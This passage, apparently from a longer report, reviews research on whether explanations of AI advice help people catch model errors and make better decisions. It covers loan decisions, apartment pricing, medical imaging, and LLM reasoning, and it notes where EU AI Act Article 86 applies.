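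It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. The EU AI Act generally applies from August 2, 2026, under its *Article 113*. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027. These include systems for credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

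## Whether explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes

Article 86 covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. Leaving a person in charge protects an applicant only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. There is a logical limit on what explanations can reveal about these errors. In experiments, people also often miss errors that an explanation shows them, though many people expect that an officer who can see the reason for a refusal will be able to tell when it is a bad one.

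### What an explanation can reveal about an error

Chen and colleagues set out the limit formally. A model g receives a record X, such as a loan application, and predicts g(X). The correct answer is Y, and the model has made an error if g(X) differs from Y. A program then calculates an explanation from the model and the record:

E = e(g, X)

LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals all work this way. Chen and colleagues also assume that g(X) is the best prediction the model can make from the record, so nothing else inside the model could improve it.

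The program that calculates the explanation is not given the correct answer, so for a given model and record it produces the same explanation whether the prediction is right or wrong. Someone who already has the prediction and knows nothing about the task therefore can't use the explanation to tell whether the prediction is right. Assuming the model already predicts as well as it can, no pattern in the explanation can reveal errors without outside knowledge, because the model could have used that pattern to predict better. The best this person can do is follow every prediction, with or without an explanation.

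Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic with a model's help. The explanation highlights the word "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled as sport. The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with that label. If the text is actually about the finances of a company that makes basketballs, a human reader who sees the highlighted word will realise at once what went wrong, but the alien won't be able to.

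A model's low confidence score often signals an error, but people know this only because someone has compared such scores with correct answers from outside the model. Chen and colleagues recommend adding information from such comparisons to explanations, such as how often the model is right when a particular word drives its prediction.

To catch a model's mistake, a person may have to supply knowledge that the explanation lacks. They may know that a feature is irrelevant, as race is to whether someone will reoffend, or that the model has an effect backwards, as when more education raises a defendant's predicted risk. Such knowledge can also lead people to see a mistake where there is none. A model that detects fake hotel reviews correctly treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, though most people would call that a mistake. The hotels were in Chicago, and people who had never stayed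 in them named the city because they couldn't describe the street or the neighbourhood.

Chen and colleagues tested how task knowledge affects people's use of explanations by asking 242 people to predict from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. One group saw the two features only as "A" and "B" and agreed with the AI's predictions 71% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw the real feature names. The researchers had invented the predictions and made half of them contradict common sense, so people who saw the real names had good reason to disagree more.

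Seventy of the participants believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When a prediction matched those beliefs, 91% agreed with it if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. When the explanation highlighted education but the prediction contradicted those beliefs, only 22% agreed. So the explanation had some effect, but people mostly judged the prediction by what they already believed. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say that it doesn't directly test their theorem.

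### Apartments with too many bathrooms

People need to know about a task to catch errors in it, but those who do may not use that knowledge. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Their four experiments, published in final form in 2021, had 3,800 participants.

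The model predicted apartment prices using a weighted sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version used only those two features and another used eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

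In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. Both groups would have made better estimates by copying the model.

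The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's price was far too high, because two of the bathrooms alone added $700,000. People know from everyday experience that a third bathroom is worth little in a one-bedroom apartment, and those who saw the formula could also see how much it was adding. Yet they corrected the price less than people who saw no formula, even though they understood the model better, as measured by simulatability. The result was the same in a second experiment, which divided prices by ten to bring them closer to those in the rest of the country.

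Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The formula may have drawn people's attention away from the apartment. People may also have kept their own estimate close to the guess they had just written down for the model's prediction. Those without the formula wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low for its prediction, and this brought their own estimate closer to the actual price.

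The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, but people who saw the model's complete formula still corrected the model less than people who didn't, so guessing first can't be the whole reason. Some people also saw a one-sentence warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and essentially eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

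Reading a model seems to help people looking for its faults more than people working through one case after another. The researchers designed their test by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule in the same way. For this reason, and because the experiments used a single formula and only a few strange apartments, the results aren't a general argument against readable models.

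### Highlighted words

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested post-hoc explanations in tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people would not do well by always following the AI or always ignoring it. They judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people. Those with the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME had picked out, and for logic questions it was a sentence or two based on a textbook.

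On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Explanations of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. Highlighted words could easily support a wrong answer because most reviews contain some evidence for each answer, as in Fok and Weld's film example.

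The AI's confidence scores were also hard to improve on as a guide to its mistakes. The AI got eight of the 50 beer reviews wrong, and seven of those were among the 25 it was least confident about. A person who read those 25 carefully and trusted the AI on the rest could have caught nearly every mistake. The scores were this useful only after the researchers had adjusted them using other reviews with known answers.

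Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. Neither design significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing only the AI's confidence, even when a person chose the highlights. Highlighting both sides only when the AI was unsure did make people less likely to follow it in those cases, but people who distrust an answer still have to find the right one.

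The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer made people about five points more accurate when the AI was wrong. People found most of its mistakes on books easy to spot, and they learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think this taught participants to rely on the AI less.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

Experts should be better at spotting a bad explanation, and regulators have counted on this. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment published in December 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose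 the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

Each clinician judged two patients without AI. They then judged three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. These were the average accuracies:

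| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

One biased model had learned to predict age, but the researchers presented it as a pneumonia detector. It gave anyone aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted the collarbones and spine instead of the lungs. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model associated being overweight with heart failure, and that its explanations highlighted body fat.

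With heatmaps, clinicians regained only about two of the eleven points they had lost to the biased advice, and that gain could have been chance. The plausible range ran from a loss of nearly three points to a gain of seven, so a moderate benefit is possible, but the study shows that heatmaps were far from a reliable safeguard.

Unlike Chen's alien, these clinicians all knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. The heatmaps were also faithful enough to reveal the fault. But as Ghassemi and colleagues pointed out, a heatmap doesn't show what the model responded to in the places it highlights. A clinician had to notice the bright collarbones, realise they weren't a harmless quirk of the picture, and set the model's advice aside. Jabbour explained that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A label such as "this score depends mainly on the patient's age"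 might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people miss errors because they stop examining the case, making them examine it before they see the machine's answer might help. The third apartment experiment did this by having a thousand new participants estimate all the prices before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. Estimating first may have made them notice the extra bathrooms, and it also gave them a number of their own to start from.

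*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) as evidence that over-reliance is often a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefits. Requiring people to make an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. If this is right, telling people to be more careful will achieve little unless checking also becomes easier or errors have worse consequences for them. It would also explain why a long explanation can fail even when it contains the clue a person needs.

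People who decide before seeing an AI's suggestion risk becoming attached to their own answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. On some questions, the team agreed on a guess, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer. Teams abandoned a correct guess for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time. But when a team had guessed wrong and one of the systems gave the same wrong answer, the agreement felt like confirmation, and the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time.

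### Five ways to present a language model's answer

The explanations in the earlier experiments were formulas, highlighted words and heatmaps. Language models instead write fluent arguments, which could be easier to check or just more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, using participants who could follow an argument but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves.

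Researchers gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

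The researchers define false trust as the share of the answers a person accepted that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What people saw | Correct judgements | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of reasoning | 56.2% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
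| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 60.4% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, because the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same background.

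The full chain of thought and the two-sided arguments tied for the highest number of correct judgements. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than the answer-only group, and wrong answers no more often, so it must have contained something useful. Even the summary led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, and it increased acceptance of right answers by considerably more.

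All of these differences may be partly due to chance. Each group made about 200 judgements, and the best and worst scores differed by roughly 13 judgements. Chance alone would often produce a gap nearly that large, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for the main percentages. The safest conclusion is that no display worked well, since guessing would have scored 50%.

The best display may also depend on how often the machine is wrong. Palod and colleagues chose the problems so that half of the answers were wrong, which favors any display that makes people suspicious. If people kept the same habits with a model that was right 95% of the time, those who saw the chain of thought would judge about 74% of answers correctly, compared with 67% for those who saw arguments for and against. The second group would do worse because the counterarguments would lead them to reject more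 right answers. Both groups would do much worse than someone who accepted every answer. People would probably become more trusting as they got used to a better model, but a display that suits an unreliable system could still be a poor choice for a reliable one.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them judge the AI's answers. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument without seeing the original reasoning. They said the same of the chain of thought in 56.5% of cases. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Sometimes a chain of thought was confusing because the model had made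 a mistake, and people were right to be suspicious of the answer.

### Giving people evidence instead of a verdict

An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the answer is wrong and the person can see the difference without solving the whole problem. An argument written to support an answer doesn't meet the first condition, because a wrong answer gets a supporting argument too. Highlighted words don't meet it either for most reviews that mix praise and criticism. The heatmaps of bones did look different when the answer was wrong, but many clinicians evidently didn't see what the difference meant.

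Quotations from outside sources have an advantage because their authors were not trying to defend the machine's answer. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with people who checked whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The study focused on 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure, and its verdict was right on only about 60% of them. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of the assistant's work.

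People who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than people without help when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%). When it was wrong, they did no worse (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be chance). People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were 86% accurate when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy.

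Another group saw two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. The arguments neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them. This is a reason not to expect too much from the two-sided arguments in Palod's study, or from Miller's proposal to give people evidence for and against each option. Opposing arguments help only if a person can tell which is stronger. A quotation can settle a factual question by itself, but a reader who can't do the physics may find both sides of an argument about physics equally convincing.

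The trivia tournament included an explanation that a person could check. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Boron is number 5 and fluorine is number 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen. One AI system used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Anyone who knew the method could quickly redo the sum. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept its answer.

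Gor and colleagues also tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that an AI's answer was right, and which predicted that people would choose it. Right answers tended to come with explanations that were coherent and showed a proper understanding of the question. People's choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Tying the answer to specific clues in the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. People gave up wrong guesses 12% more often when explanations did this. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so easier questions may account for some of the pattern. A system could also learn to add quotations for effect, which would easily mislead players who trust an explanation because it seems to offer evidence.

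Even good evidence may stop being useful as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of fact-checkers, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than no help. An organisation that tests an explanation on new staff would need to test it again once they know the job.

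## Whether people with explained advice decide better

Individual experiments on explained advice gave mixed results, so researchers have pooled many of them to see whether explanations improve decisions on average. The answer depends on what they compare explained advice with, and people often confuse the different comparisons.

### Three comparisons

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers on old applications where it knows who repaid:

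| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% |
| Officers with the model's advice | 77% |
| Officers with the advice and an explanation | 78% |
| The model alone | 80% |

Officers who get explained advice make eight more correct decisions in every hundred than officers who get no advice. The advice alone accounts for seven of those eight and the explanation adds only one, though a company selling the system could truthfully advertise all eight. The bank would have done better still by following the model every time.

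Only the comparison with the better of person and machine alone tests for synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of errors:

error of the pair < min(error of the person, error of the machine)

They point out that a pair can meet this condition and still be bad at the task. For example, an officer who is right 52% of the time and a model that is right 55% of the time would achieve synergy by reaching 57% together. The condition also doesn't account for the officer's time, and a pair can do better on average while making worse decisions for one group of applicants.

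To combine experiments on different tasks, researchers convert each result to a standardized effect size. They divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

A common version, Hedges' g, also reduces the result slightly for small samples. For synergy, the formula becomes

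synergy = (average of the pair − higher of the two averages alone) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation in the bank's test is 10 points, explained advice has an effect of 0.8 compared with no advice and 0.1 compared with advice alone. Its synergy is −0.2.

### What the pooled experiments found

A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (summarised in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review drew 370 effect sizes from 74 studies, on tasks that included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. Pairs tended to achieve synergy, meaning they did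 better than either the person or the AI alone, when the person was more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores led to synergy.

Advice can help people even when synergy is negative. The bank's officers do worse than the model alone, but much better than they would without its advice.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the other two comparisons. He pooled 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers, such as whether a borrower would repay. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve:

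| Explained advice compared with | Effect size | The average person with explained advice beats |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.52 | 70% of people without advice |
| Advice alone | 0.09 | 54% of people with advice alone |
| Advice alone, studies with the least risk of bias | 0.05 | 52% of people with advice alone |

If the standard deviation were 10 points, these three effects would mean about 5, 1 and 0.5 more correct decisions in a hundred. The last effect could easily be due to chance. Its plausible range is −0.04 to 0.14 standard deviations, so a small benefit is possible, but a large average benefit is unlikely.

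Haag rated a study's risk of bias higher if, for example, the study didn't say how it assigned people to groups or left many participants out of the analysis. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.28 in those with the highest risk, which suggests that even 0.09 is too high. In the comparison with no advice, the lowest-risk studies instead found a larger benefit (0.62) than the others. So there is good evidence that AI advice with an explanation helps people, but little evidence that the explanation itself adds to the benefit.

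Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the results provide little evidence about models that people can read. Haag also left out experiments where people saw explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them judge the advice. If the bank's officers overrule the model at random in one case out of 20, they will be right 77% of the time. If an explanation leads them to overrule it in only one case out of 30, still at random, they will be right 78% of the time without understanding anything better.

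Something like this may have happened in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people more accurate, but by making them follow the advice more, whether or not it was right. This can bring people closer to the AI's accuracy but not above it. The researchers also showed some participants the AI's separate conclusions from the car's photographs and from its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Disagreement didn't change people's decisions.

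### When a pair can beat both partners

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what a pair needs for synergy. Take a yes-or-no question that the person and the machine each answer separately, after which the person makes the final decision. If the person always keeps an answer that both gave, the pair can differ from either partner only where the two disagree. It follows that

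pair's accuracy − machine's accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly overrules the machine − share where the person wrongly overrules it

pair's accuracy − person's accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly gives way − share where the person wrongly gives way

Synergy requires both differences to be positive, and for the bank's officers the first is negative. In every hundred cases they might rightly overrule the model three times and wrongly overrule it five times, which would lower accuracy from 80% to 78%. An explanation produces synergy only if it changes this balance by helping officers recognise when they are right to disagree with the model.

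A person and a machine have the most to gain from working together when they make different mistakes. In a study of brain scans, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI found, and the AI missed 45, all of which the radiologists found. A hospital that treated every scan as a bleed if either the radiologists or the AI reported one would have missed none. But the AI also reported bleeds in about one in eight of the scans that had none, compared with about one in 600 for the radiologists. To benefit from the AI without all those false alarms, a radiologist has to work out which of the bleeds reported only by the AI are real.

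Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical datasets. In each one, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
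| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The pairs achieved synergy in the last three, the same three where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. This matches the pattern in Vaccaro's review. Campagner and colleagues call the other four cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

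Their counts suggest that clinicians in those four datasets deferred to the AI too little, not too much. When a clinician's first answer was wrong and the AI was right (2,016 cases), the clinician kept the wrong answer 66% of the time. When the clinician was right and the AI was wrong (1,188 cases), the clinician gave up the right answer 14% of the time. Clinicians often overruled the AI, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Making people answer first can protect them from bad advice, as the third apartment experiment showed, but here it may have made clinicians more likely to keep their own wrong answers.

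Part of the nine-point gain on spinal X-rays may have come from clinicians looking at the X-rays a second time. In ten of the 288 decisions, the clinician and the AI gave the same wrong answer, and the clinician then switched to the right one. The AI's answer can't have prompted those switches, but a second look may have, and it could also account for some of the other improvements.

### Doctors who reject good advice

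Other medical studies have also found that rejecting good advice hurts doctors' accuracy more than accepting bad advice. *Calibrating Reliance*, which covers more than 300 medical professionals and several of the same kinds of task, reports that AI advice raised accuracy by only two points on average. Ignoring useful advice was more common than following bad advice and did more harm to accuracy.

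In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 brain scans. Each participant saw every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer explained by marks on the scan. The marks made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

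*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial, and Yesil (2026) reports its figures in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. When the AI was right and marked the scan, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A doctor who would be right 75% of the time alone would then be right about 85% of the time. But this figure compares explained advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of both the AI's answer and its marks. It also excludes the cases where the AI was wrong.

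The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans, which partly explains why rejecting right advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. In 50 scans, a doctor has 40 chances to reject right advice and only 10 to accept wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice could do more harm.

Marks on a scan show a doctor where to look, and the doctor can then check whether there is blood at that spot. Other kinds of explanation have been less helpful. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from images. Seeing explanations with the model's estimate didn't help the clinicians significantly more than seeing the estimate alone, and some did worse with explanations. HospiMedica reports that in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians did best when they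 saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The AI was better than people when a disease was hard to see, and people were better when a picture contained something unusual. Clinicians and the AI could therefore have done better together than either did alone, but the explanations didn't help clinicians achieve this.

### Learning from outcomes

Berger and colleagues think most experiments never gave people a chance to learn when to trust the machine. In a version of their paper dated August 27, 2026, they checked all 74 studies in Vaccaro's review for whether participants got feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies gave feedback to any group.

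Synergy was positive (0.30) when people had both explanations and feedback, but negative (−0.31) when they had explanations without feedback. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

People may need both explanations and feedback on whether a model's recommendations were right to make better decisions with its advice. A loan officer who gets both might notice after several months that the model is usually wrong when it refuses someone mainly for being new in a job. The officer needs the explanations to identify those refusals and the feedback to learn that they were mistakes.

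The evidence for this is still weak. The positive result comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no synergy. The negative result comes from 148 effect sizes and is more certain, with a range from −0.48 to −0.11. The estimated difference between the two conditions is 0.60, but its range starts at zero.

The result is also correlational. No study in the review gave feedback to some people at random and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues had to compare different experiments. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped people. For example, Bansal's participants got feedback on the book reviews, where most of the AI's mistakes were also easy to spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, adjusting for other features of the studies, and the direction of the effects stayed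 the same. But they could adjust only for recorded features, and they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

They also note that people learn little from feedback that is late or unreliable. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. A loan officer who follows the model's wrong advice to refuse someone therefore never learns that it was a mistake.

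### Physicians who saw the results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians right after each treatment decision whether the patient had recovered. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

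The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Yet the physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving an average of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

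Following the labels also produced evidence that seemed to support them. At those rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who compared the totals would conclude that the AI was right. To see the mistake, the physician had to compare the two groups using only the patients who had received the drug.

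That can't be the whole explanation, because the second experiment removed the misleading difference. This time the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, or about 21 of 30 in each group. The 118 physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

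These results show that immediate feedback alone isn't enough, even for doctors. They don't contradict Berger's idea that people need explanations and feedback together, because these physicians saw a label with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the bad labels, or given the physicians another reason to believe them.

The task was artificial. Doctors normally know something about the disease and the patient, but these physicians, recruited online, had only the label and the outcomes. Nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. If they assumed that the labels were based on thousands of earlier patients, they could reasonably give less weight to 60 new ones. But that was a weak reason to believe that the useless drug worked, since the instructions said that its effectiveness was unproven.

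### Experiments that nobody could pass

Participants in these experiments often differ from the people who will use the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and the participants were novices in 20 of them. Measures meant to help participants judge the advice correctly, including explanations, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

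Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline made a deeper objection in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful* (2025). According to Berger and colleagues, the objection is that many experiments give participants too little information for even an ideally rational person to find the correct answer. Hullman and her co-authors conclude that claims about human bias in following AI advice are too pessimistic.

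Participants in a study may see a loan application, the model's recommendation and a list of feature attributions, but never learn how often the model is right or how many applicants default. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out whether to follow the model. Yet the experimenter will record over-reliance whenever someone follows advice that turns out to be wrong, as in Fok and Weld's example of two identical applicants.

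One remedy is to calculate in advance the best score anyone could achieve with the information participants will see. If an ideal officer could reach only 81% on the bank's test, any explanation could improve on the model's 80% by at most one point. If an ideal officer could reach 95%, a score of 78% would show that people had missed a lot of useful information, and a better explanation might help them find it.

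The objection weakens the claim that people reason badly about AI advice. It also weakens the claim that explanations can't produce synergy, since some experiments may have left no room for it. But it doesn't change Haag's finding that the explanations people received added very little. It applies less to the physicians' experiments, because the outcomes of 60 patients were enough to show that something was wrong with the labels. Loan officers may face the same impossible task as the participants if their bank doesn't tell them how often its model is right.

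## Making understanding run both ways

In the experiments on machine advice, people who had information the model lacked could use it only by overruling the model one case at a time. The model would still make the same mistake with the next applicant. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the machine should be able to use what the person knows.

With enough data and computing power, a program might work out for itself what experts already know, but in practice both are often scarce. Experts should therefore offer facts that could help the program, even when they don't know whether it lacks data, since it can ignore what it already has. This argument assumes that the expert is right, and a program that learned from surgeons when radical mastectomy was standard would have learned their mistake.

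### Two signs that a message got through

Srinivasan and colleagues don't define intelligibility. They propose two axioms for recognising it:

- If a machine performs better because it uses a person's knowledge, the knowledge is intelligible to the machine.
- If a person refutes a machine's explanation, the explanation is intelligible to the person.

To refute an explanation here means to judge it wrong or incomplete. Each axiom works in one direction only, though the axioms look circular because a machine could hardly use knowledge that was unintelligible to it. In the example of the scattered points, the geographer's map made the machine more accurate, so the map was intelligible to it. The map would not improve the accuracy of a machine that already stored the world's coastlines, and the axiom would then support no conclusion. Similarly, a doctor who accepts an explanation instead of refuting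 it may still understand it fully.

Their main evidence about machines comes from drug design, where programs predict from a molecule's structure whether it will be active, toxic or soluble. Researchers gave two kinds of neural network about 100 definitions that chemists use, such as those of ring structures and of groups of atoms that react in typical ways. They compared the results with and without the definitions on 73 datasets:

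| Type of network | Better with chemists' knowledge | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71 | 0 | 2 |
| Graph neural network | 63 | 9 | 1 |

The graph network works directly on the pattern of atoms and bonds, which may be why it improved less often. An older study of toxic chemicals gave two rule-learning programs the same knowledge in the same form, and adding one piece of it made one program more accurate and the other less accurate. So whether knowledge is intelligible depends on the machine or person receiving it.

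These results show that expert knowledge can help a machine, but calling that knowledge "intelligible" to the machine is a strong claim. The networks became more accurate when they had the definition of a ring, which they could do without understanding why rings matter to a chemist. If improved accuracy were enough, any useful input would count as intelligible, including more precise temperature readings in a weather model.

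The refutation axiom has a similar weakness. A person may call an explanation wrong because they understand it and see a mistake, or because it makes no sense to them, and a bare "wrong" doesn't show which. A senior radiologist read a program's explanations of 30 chest X-rays and refuted 13. In one case, the program had ruled out Covid partly because it found little sign of clouding in the lungs. The radiologist replied that it had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung, which clearly shows understanding of the explanation.

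The program could not use the radiologist's reply because its makers had provided no way to change the model once it was built. Srinivasan and colleagues compare such systems to a car that displays its speed in furlongs per fortnight and does nothing when the driver brakes.

### Correcting MYCIN

Some early systems did respond to corrections. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics, using rules that experts had written. One rule gave weak evidence (0.3 on a scale up to 1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* if the organism was rod-shaped, stained Gram-negative, could live with or without oxygen, and belonged to no known family.

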